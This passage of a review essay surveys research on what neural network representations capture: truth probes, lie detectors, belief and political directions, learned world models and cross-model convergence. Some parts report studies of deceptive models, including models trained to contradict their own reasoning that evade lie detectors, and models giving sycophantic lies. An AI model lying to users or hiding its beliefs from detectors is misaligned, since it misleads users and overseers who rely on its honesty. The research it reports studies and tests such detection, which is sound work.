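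These probes may not be reading Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film-review test may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the vectors still contained the information about the reviews. The search had found whatever stood out most, and the consistency requirement didn't rule it out. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so someone could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

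### What a truth direction is a direction of

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that two early kinds of truth probe, one trained on labelled statements and the other from Burns and colleagues, failed to generalise in very basic ways. Some failed when a statement contained the word "not". One possible reason is that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" learns to associate Paris with France, and so also classifies "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

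Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, dealt with this by training probes on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" could tell correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones more than 95 percent of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked how much of this result the wording alone could explain. On the same transfer from comparisons to translations, a predictor given only the words of the statements scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the original probes scored 0.97. Marks and Tegmark also changed the models' behavior by adding the difference between the average true and average false statement vectors to the vectors of false translations. The smaller of the two models came 85 percent of the way to treating those translations as true.

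They could also rule out that the probes detect only how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. But they say they can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed, because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial. Everyone who knows where Paris is agrees about it, as in the first three rows of the vault table.

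*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible account of how such directions arise. The paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helps prediction because one false statement makes others more likely. Real text has this pattern partly because the statements on a page share an author. If a page says that the Moon landing was filmed in a studio, more false claims are likely to follow, so the direction that helps predict them may represent the kind of writer as much as the facts.

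By 2026 researchers had mostly stopped looking for a single truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe can be nearly perfect on plain statements from the fourth layer on but mislabel almost all of their negations until the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes truth directions ranging from general to domain-specific. Probes transferred well among most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Fiction was one of the kinds tested, and if a probe trained on real geography also accepts true statements about Middle-earth, it is detecting something closer to "fits the relevant account" than to "matches the world".

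The most direct test of truth against belief is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. For each question, they collected the character's false answer and the true answer the same model gives as an ordinary assistant. They then gave each probe an AUC score, as for the pain axis. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the false answers above the true ones.

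It mattered a great deal which instructions came before the answers. If each answer follows the instructions that produced it, a probe can succeed by noticing who is speaking. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's instructions. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it: told to use square brackets for 7 + 6, the model answers "(13)" or "[11]". For Llama 3.3 70B, the scores included these:

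| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both after the character's instructions | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

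The probes in the middle two rows do well on the first test but then give the flat-earther's answers higher scores. Even the probe trained on plain statements scores obedient answers as true. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, whose training included cases where the model was told to answer wrongly, so the obedient answer was not always the true one.

The probe's success is real progress, but it doesn't cover the case in the fourth row of the vault table. Von Klinski and colleagues defined truth as what the model says in its usual role as an assistant, and they dropped every question that it answered wrongly in that role. On all the remaining questions, the assistant's usual answers match the facts and presumably the opinion of most educated people. The probe can tell a flat-earther's view from the assistant's, but nobody knows whether it would follow the facts or the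 assistant's view if that view were a widespread mistake.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Lie detectors that had worked on models merely told to lie did much worse on the trained models, whether the detectors used activations or output probabilities. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

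### Beliefs and politics inside the vectors

If probes can confuse truth with somebody's opinion, models presumably represent opinions, and there is direct evidence that they do. Suppose that in a story Ann puts milk in the fridge and leaves, and her brother drinks it. A reader keeps track of both the empty carton and Ann's belief that there is still milk. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes on a language model's activations could read both what a character believes and what is true in the story. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs.

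Kim and colleagues (2025) studied political outlook in a similar way. They asked three language models to write as particular members of the US Congress, then trained probes on the activations to predict each member's position on a left–right scale that political scientists calculate from votes. The same probes also worked for news outlets, which were not in their training data. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that political perspective lies along roughly straight directions in a model. A politician's voting record is a measurement, so by the standard used for house prices, a vector that predicts it captures something objective about a perspective.

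A viewpoint can also affect the vectors of ordinary words. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) told language models to adopt a liberal or a conservative outlook and collected their vectors for the 10,000 most common English words. Vectors that reflected the assigned outlook formed in the second half of the layers. So the same model can arrange the same words in more than one way, and a kernel computed from its vectors depends on the viewpoint it has adopted.

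A model can represent a belief and still handle it incorrectly in an answer. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can keep belief, knowledge and fact apart. Some questions state a belief and ask about it, as in "I believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Do I believe that the Sun goes round the Earth?" The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. When the stated belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 percent, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 to 14.4 percent.

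These models seem to give a fact when someone asks for a belief, which is the reverse of the human simulator's mistake in the vault. In the 2024 version of *Belief in the Machine*, models scored 80.7 percent on third-person beliefs and 54.4 percent on first-person beliefs. A model that can represent "Mary believes" can probably also represent "I believe", so part of the failure may come from later training that rewards correcting users. The study tested answers, not vectors, and newer models may do better.

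### Many perspectives, or an average of them

A model that represents who believes what has arguably taken a step towards objectivity, because it represents a perspective as a fact about the people who hold it. "The Earth is flat" is false, but "flat-earthers say that the Earth is flat" is true for everyone. A static embedding can't separate perspectives in this way.

The opposing view is that a model trained on what people write can at best average their opinions. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares, however much text there is. Suppose each writer's estimate of some temperature has a personal error of typically 10 degrees, and all of them share an error of 5 degrees. The typical error of the average of N estimates is then √(5² + 10²/N), which is 11.2 degrees for one writer, 5.1 for a hundred and 5.0 for a million.

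There is evidence that a large language model keeps characters and political outlooks apart, so it isn't quite an average of them. Its usual answers aren't in the middle either. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* cites findings that models tuned on human feedback agree most closely with liberal, well-educated and high-income respondents. But a model could represent many perspectives perfectly without marking any of them as true. Each can be consistent, as Farquhar and colleagues' proof requires.

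Text that depends on the facts, and not on anyone's opinion of them, could show which of two conflicting claims is true. Flat-earthers usually draw the Earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre. On that map, Sydney and Santiago are about 25,600 kilometres apart, a 28-hour flight at 900 kilometres an hour. On a globe the distance is about 11,300 kilometres, which would take 12 and a half hours. Airlines publish timetables to sell seats, and the times fit the globe. Representing the Earth as round therefore helps a model predict flight times, sunsets and eclipses, no matter how many people write that it is flat. In principle, this could hold even if everyone wrote that.

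How much this helps depends on the subject. If everyone shares a mistaken belief about something that leaves no other trace in the text, a model can't distinguish that belief from a fact. Evidence like a timetable doesn't address whether a tax is fair, so the most a model can learn about that from text may be who holds which view.

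## Experiments in which the true structure is known

Nobody can list everything that shaped a page of newspaper text, so researchers can check a language model's vectors against only some of those factors. In an artificial world, the experimenter chooses the latent variables, generates the data from them and can compare a network's vectors with every one of those variables. The experimenter can also choose the observer's viewpoint, for example by giving a network the positions of the planets only as seen from Earth.

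### Mars seen from Earth

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduces SciNet, a network that imitates a simplified version of how physicists work. An encoder compresses a series of observations into a few numbers. A decoder then answers a question, such as where a pendulum will be in eight seconds, using only the question and those numbers. Training rewards correct answers without specifying what the numbers should mean, but they must contain the information needed to answer the questions.

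In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of an object oscillating on a spring as its motion died away. The spring's stiffness and the amount of damping varied between simulations. SciNet could represent each simulation with three numbers. It used one for stiffness and one for damping, and left the third nearly constant. This separation was easier to learn because the training penalised numbers that depended on one another, and stiffness and damping varied independently in the simulated data.

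For the planets, Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. The network received the directions of the Sun and Mars, measured against the stars, on one date and had to predict them for up to 50 weeks afterwards. It could store two numbers, and it could update them each week only by adding a constant to each:

r(next week) = r(this week) + b

This rule explains much of the result. The simulated orbits are circular, so Earth's angle measured at the Sun grows by about 6.9° every week and Mars's by about 3.7°. The direction of Mars from Earth changes unevenly. Mars appears to move backwards by about 2.5° in the week after Earth overtakes it, and forwards by about 5° in the week after it passes behind the Sun. A network that simply stored this direction could not update it by adding a constant.

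SciNet's predictions had a typical error of less than 0.4 percent of a full circle (about 1.4°). The two stored numbers were linear combinations of the two Sun-centred angles. Such combinations satisfy the rule just as well as the angles do. For example, the sum of the angles grows by 10.6° a week and their difference by 3.2°.

The network had never received a Sun-centred angle for Mars, so it had learned to convert one viewpoint into another. But the designers supplied much of what it needed, including the two slots, the additive rule and the circular orbits. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which uses the same physical set-up, notes that the result presupposes hidden quantities that change uniformly over time. Iten and colleagues say that the properties of a good representation are chosen, not determined by the physical system. The input also practically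 contained one of the two angles already, because the Sun's direction from Earth is Earth's direction from the Sun plus half a turn.

The result also does not show that the Earth moves. In the system of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, the Earth stands still, the Sun circles the Earth, and Mars circles the Sun. The directions from the Sun to Mars and from the Sun to the Earth are the same in his system as in Copernicus's, so SciNet's two numbers fit both. The network found quantities on which the two astronomers would agree, which is close to what Weyl meant by objectivity.

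### The right number of variables

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) imposed less structure in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*. They trained networks to predict the next frames of videos of moving objects, then estimated from the networks' compressed versions of the frames how many variables each system needs. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, needs four variables, and physicists usually choose two angles and the speeds at which they change. The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7.

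Two of the variables roughly followed the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to anything they knew. When they restarted the program, they got the same number of variables but different ones.

We would expect this from the identifiability theorems, since any smooth and reversible recombination of the four variables predicts the pendulum equally well. Every such recombination also has four variables, so an observer from another planet could agree with us about the number. The choice of angles and speeds depends on a further preference, perhaps for short equations or for quantities people can measure with a protractor and a clock.

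### A board that the network never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next square. It was not given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent.

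After training, only 0.01 percent of Othello-GPT's top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93 percent before. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

The researchers then used probes to read the board from the network's vectors. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires following every flip. This makes Othello a better test than the geography in word counts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count that geography as learned if a probe could read it just as simply from the data. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of the squares, hardly better than on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent.

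To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues altered its vectors until the probe's output for one disc changed, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

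Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network's vectors represent each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and that a linear probe reads this well. Earlier probes had tested for a different property, which made the network seem to store the board in a complicated, nonlinear way.

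Black and white had been so hard to find because a disc's color depends on the product of two numbers. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the product is +1, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are black, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are white. Any weighted sum of the two numbers has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so no linear probe can separate them.

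The network's vectors therefore represented the game from the perspective of the player to move, even though the game world was completely known and no human text was involved. This is efficient because the rules are the same for both players. A spectator's description in terms of black and white is equally accurate, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

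Other networks seem to do much the same. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that an unsupervised method matched those features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

### Good predictions from a bad map

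A network can predict well without a coherent picture of what it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the proposed routes contained streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. When the researchers forced the models to take a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the share of successful trips fell from nearly all to about two thirds. Models trained on random drives handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because efficient routes rarely include recoveries from wrong turns.

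In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler also predicted orbits well, using ellipses, before Newton explained them by a force. The paper therefore tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's force law or only how to predict orbits.

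Vafa and colleagues doubted that ordinary probes could settle this, because several structures may be readable from the same vectors. They proposed an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. If the model has learned a world, its predictions should depend only on the state of that world.

Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at 3. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled sequences and look at its answers for the others. After many rounds with new labels, they calculate two scores:

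- Respecting state: how often the model gives the same answer to two sequences that end in the same state.
- Distinguishing state: how often it gives different answers to two sequences that end in different states.

Both scores are necessary because a model that always output 0 would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states. Vafa and colleagues report both scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer trained on the five-position line scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, although its top prediction for the next step was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state, the same as an untrained one, and was worse than the untrained one at distinguishing states.

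That seems to conflict with the evidence for a board inside Othello-GPT. This may be partly because different boards can allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board, many of the wrong boards had exactly the right legal moves. The training task requires a network to know which moves are possible, and the network gains less from distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. The two results also concern different abilities. Li and colleagues showed that the network uses the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues showed that it doesn't rely on the board when it learns something else.

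For the planets, they trained the transformer further to predict gravitational forces, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

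The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which no learner could infer accurately from the planet's path. The path depends on the Sun's mass but hardly at all on the planet's own, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. A learner could still have found that the force weakens with the square of the distance, which the transformer also missed.

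### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe read the coordinates from the bins' vectors with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can't compute distances or forces without accurate positions. In a simpler, one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

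They therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the version with bins.

Even so, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues also shortened its memory of past positions. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position can be calculated from just its two latest ones. For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the Sun's pull at that distance is 1, with a time step of 0.2. Suppose its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.980, −0.199). If it repeated its last step, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull changes this by 0.2² × (−1, 0) = (−0.04, 0), giving (0.980, 0.199), which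 matches the true position to three decimal places.

A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like this pull. One that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Linear probes found the corresponding quantities, with these values of R²:

| What the probe reads | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
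| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the more accurate network isn't necessarily the one that learned the description used to generate the data. Both descriptions are true of these orbits, and the network learned one or the other depending on how much of the past it had access to. Newton's has the advantage of also covering objects that do not move in ellipses, such as falling apples and some comets. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would do better on unfamiliar cases.

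Their result answers only part of the challenge. They relied on linear probes, which Vafa and colleagues had set out to improve on, and they simplified the physics by giving every orbit the same central mass, so the force depended on position alone. They also chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need two. They call it a minimal assumption that the future depends on the immediate past, and it is a much weaker hint than the law itself. Lemos and colleagues had recovered the law of gravitation in a 2023 study, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. But someone studying an unknown process would not know how short the memory should be.

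### One map from many tasks

Changing the questions a network is trained to answer can also change its representation. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), Park used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as the world and named each city with an arbitrary number. Park trained transformers on the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, without giving them the coordinates. The questions included the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two line segments cross.

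Networks could learn six of the seven tasks when trained on each one alone, and linear probes could read the coordinates from most of these networks. But their vectors formed quite different shapes. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a curved sheet, and the compass-direction task separate clusters. Enough distances determine the whole map, except for its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. The networks therefore arranged nearly the same available information in different ways, as observers with different interests might.

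Park compared the networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two kernels match apart from scale and lower when they differ. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common. Their average score levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a world map was visible in the main directions of variation without a probe. Networks could learn the crossing task alongside any other task, though none had learned it alone.

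This supports one of Huh and colleagues' reasons for expecting convergence, which is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. Park calls the evidence partial because all the networks were small and had the same architecture.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. After training on angle questions, the network could also answer other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after training on distance questions, it could answer only those. Combining distances with another task often gave worse results than the other task alone. When the further training included distances, a probe trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it left distances out. The location of Atlantis did not cause these problems, because a network trained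 on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as well as any others.

So a network can have an accurate map and still fail to use it when it learns something new, which may be what happened in the tests of Vafa and colleagues. A poor score on their probe therefore shows that one can't rely on a map to organise what the model learns next, but the model may still have one.

### Learning without language

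Some researchers hope to avoid the human perspective in text by training a network on an agent's own movements. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) simulated an agent that moves at random through an empty room and sees only a small patch of floor in front of it. A network compressed each view into 32 numbers and learned to predict the next view's numbers from the agent's action.

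After 100,000 steps, a linear probe could tell which of four directions the agent was facing 64.7 percent of the time, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give 25 percent, but an untrained network gave 54.7 percent, so training added ten points. In the run that Fang reports in detail, the score after 5,000 steps was 51.0 percent, below the untrained network's, although the accompanying text describes all the scores as consistently above it. Similarities between vectors also matched distances in the room better after training, but the match was still weak, with a correlation of 0.144 compared with 0.029.

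Fang argues that the geometry of the room organises the representation. Fang's evidence is that strengthening a penalty that pulls all the vectors towards the same distribution made the predictions and the reading of direction fail together. But the network ended up giving every view the same vector, which destroys all information, so the failure isn't evidence for geometry in particular.

The experiment involved no human writers, but its data still depended on an observer's viewpoint. In a square, empty room, the view facing north from one spot can be identical to the view facing east from another, so no network that works from a single view could always tell them apart. The designers of the simulation chose to let Fang's agent see what lies in front of it. The structure that Fang calls semantic consists of direction and position, which are a small part of what people mean by words.

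### What artificial worlds leave out

Networks in these experiments came closest to the generating structure when their training covered the possibilities broadly and their built-in restrictions suited the process behind the data. It also helped if the task required the whole state of the world, or if several tasks required different parts of it. Human text best meets the condition of having several tasks, because predicting it involves an enormous variety of them. But it covers the world very unevenly, and nobody knows which restrictions would suit the process that produces it.

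Othello gives a small example of uneven sampling. Li and colleagues trained a second network on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by experts. The best probe misclassified 9.4 percent of squares for this network, compared with 1.7 percent for the network trained on random games, and 5 percent of the expert-trained network's top predictions were illegal moves. The expert collection was far smaller than the set of random games, which may explain most of the difference. But experts also avoid most legal moves, much as writers leave out most true sentences. The expert-trained network's predictions depended on many squares that did not affect whether a move was legal, which makes sense if the network had learned something about how people try to win.

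Artificial worlds also tend to have accurate and complete records, without the shared mistakes and reporting bias of human text. Park computed the answers to all seven tasks from the same correct coordinates. An Othello transcript lists every move, and SciNet's simulated data included an observation of Mars for every week, even when the planet was behind the Sun. A test closer to human text would simulate both the weather and newspaper reporters with known habits, then check whether vectors learned from their reports recover the weather, the habits or a mixture of the two.

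## Agreement between independently trained models

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasoning is similar to the inference that when two witnesses who have never met describe the same car, the simplest explanation is usually that both saw it. They call the shared model the platonic representation, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

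### The evidence for convergence

To compare a model of pictures with a model of text, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model turned each picture into a vector, and the language model did the same for each caption. The researchers then looked up each item's k nearest neighbours in both spaces and counted how many appeared in both lists:

score = shared neighbours / k

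Suppose k is 3 and the item is a photograph of a cat. The vision model's nearest pictures show a kitten, a fox and a cushion. The language model's nearest captions belong to the pictures of the kitten, a vet and a dog. Only the kitten is in both lists, so this item's score is 1/3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 if the two lists match for every item.

With k = 10, language models that predicted text better also agreed more closely with vision models. Language models that agreed more closely with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar kernels, while the weaker ones differed from each other in many ways.

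The highest score between an image model and a text model was 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures toward convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, as the city maps in Park's networks illustrated. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, so if there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to come close to it than two small ones. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the data equally well.

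Ramidi and Scharp object that these pressures explain why agreement might grow but not why there is any at all. The pressures also don't ensure that models converge on the world itself. Two networks trained on the same newspapers would be under all three pressures, and could converge on the newspapers' account of events rather than the events themselves.

A mathematical argument fills part of this gap. Suppose the world is a series of events, and an observation turns each event into pixels or words. If every event always produces the same observation, and no two events produce the same one, then observing only renames the events. For any two events z₁ and z₂ with observations x₁ and x₂,

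PMI(x₁, x₂) = PMI(z₁, z₂)

Learners whose dot products equal PMI plus a constant will therefore learn the same kernel, up to that constant, whether they train on pixels or words. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the underlying assumption more generally: a single latent space generates all observations in every domain.

A junction with a single lamp shows what happens when an observation loses information. The lamp is red or green, and drivers either brake or go. At 100 moments, the counts are:

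| | Drivers brake | Drivers go |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp is red | 40 | 10 |
| Lamp is green | 10 | 40 |

In colour film of the junction, PMI(red, brake) = ln [0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. A complete written record in French, with "rouge" for red, gives the same value. But in black-and-white film, both lamps may appear as the same grey. The lamp is then always grey, drivers brake half the time, and PMI(grey, brake) = ln [0.5 / (1 × 0.5)] = 0. A model would learn no connection between the lamp and braking, however much of this film it was trained on.

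The argument also fails if the observer leaves events out. Suppose a reporter describes all ten moments when someone drove through a red light, but only one in five of the others. The words still match the described events one to one, but the counts are now 8, 10, 2 and 8, and PMI(red, brake) falls to about 0.22. If the film's editor prefers the same dramatic moments, the film and the text will agree, but both will misrepresent the junction.

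Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. They ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. They suggest that when one kind of data contains less information than another, the information they share limits how much the models can agree. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models.

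### Translation without a dictionary

The strongest later evidence comes from Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They consider someone who has a database of text vectors but neither the texts nor the model that produced the vectors. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of a model the person does have.

One network converts vectors from each space into a common space and from there into the other. Training pushes it to meet four demands at once:

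- A vector converted into the common space and straight back should not change.
- A vector translated into the other space and back again should return to where it started.
- A second network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- Two texts should be about as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two models' embeddings without using any pair of vectors for the same text. They trained on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates belonged to the same passage. The nearest one did 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models.

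They also report cosines of up to 0.92 between the translated vector and the correct one, but these are less informative. For one pair of models, vec2vec and a simpler method both reached an average cosine of 0.83, but vec2vec found the right passage 84 percent of the time and the simpler method almost never did. A high cosine may only mean that all the vectors in a space point in roughly the same direction.

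Some of the successes are also less surprising because three of the models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors could be matched almost perfectly without any translation. Translating between models with different origins is more impressive, but accuracy for those pairs ranged from 1 to 60 percent when Jha and colleagues applied the translators to medical records. Accuracy when translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, never exceeded 35 percent.

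Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. They claim only that models with the same objective and the same kind of data share a geometry that a translator can learn. All these models learned from text that people wrote, so the translators would work just as well if the shared geometry reflected human habits of description.

Schnaus and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp describe, matched ten categories of picture to ten words using only the similarities within each set. The two sets can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, and in the best cases the pairing that fitted the similarities most closely was entirely correct. A classifier they built this way, without any labelled pictures, was right 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) caution in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such results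 come from small sets of categories and don't carry over to real collections of pictures and text.

### How much agreement chance produces

Two unrelated models usually get a nonzero similarity score by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for some measures this chance score grows with model size. Larger models could therefore appear to agree more even if they are not converging.

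Part of the problem is width, the number of entries in each vector. CKA, the kernel comparison that Park used, adds up squared correlations between every entry of one model's vectors and every entry of the other's. Even unrelated entries have small correlations in a finite sample, and wider vectors have more of them to add up. If both models assign d independent random numbers to each of n items, linear CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for vectors of 100 entries and 0.8 for vectors of 4,000.

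Depth also raises the score. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match, as Huh and colleagues did. Deeper models have more pairs to compare, so their best match tends to be higher by chance. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 10 independent comparisons would typically be about 0.13, and the best of 1,000 about 0.165. The effect is smaller in real models because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

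The mutual nearest-neighbour score is much less sensitive to width. Take 1,001 items and k = 10. For any item, one model picks 10 neighbours out of the other 1,000. If the second model is unrelated, each of its own 10 picks has a chance of 10 in 1,000 of being on the first model's list. The expected score is therefore

k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01

whether the vectors have a hundred entries or four thousand. The best picture–text score of 0.16 is well above this, although searching over layers raises the chance level somewhat.

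Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After 200 shuffles they have 200 scores that could only be due to chance. They rank these together with the real score and take the value at the 95th percentile as a threshold τ. A real score s above the threshold becomes

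corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and anything below it becomes 0. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 shrinks to 0.11, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and they no longer saw a systematic increase with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Agreement therefore increased on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

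Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry. They describe it as a refinement of the platonic one, since two models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA, which was part of why they chose the neighbour score. They argued that a measure need not capture exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The correction therefore weakens the broad version of their hypothesis more than it weakens their main experiment.

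### Coarse and fine agreement

How closely an item's ten nearest neighbours resemble it depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest match for a red sports car may be a lorry in both models, simply because there are no other cars. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest match may be another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

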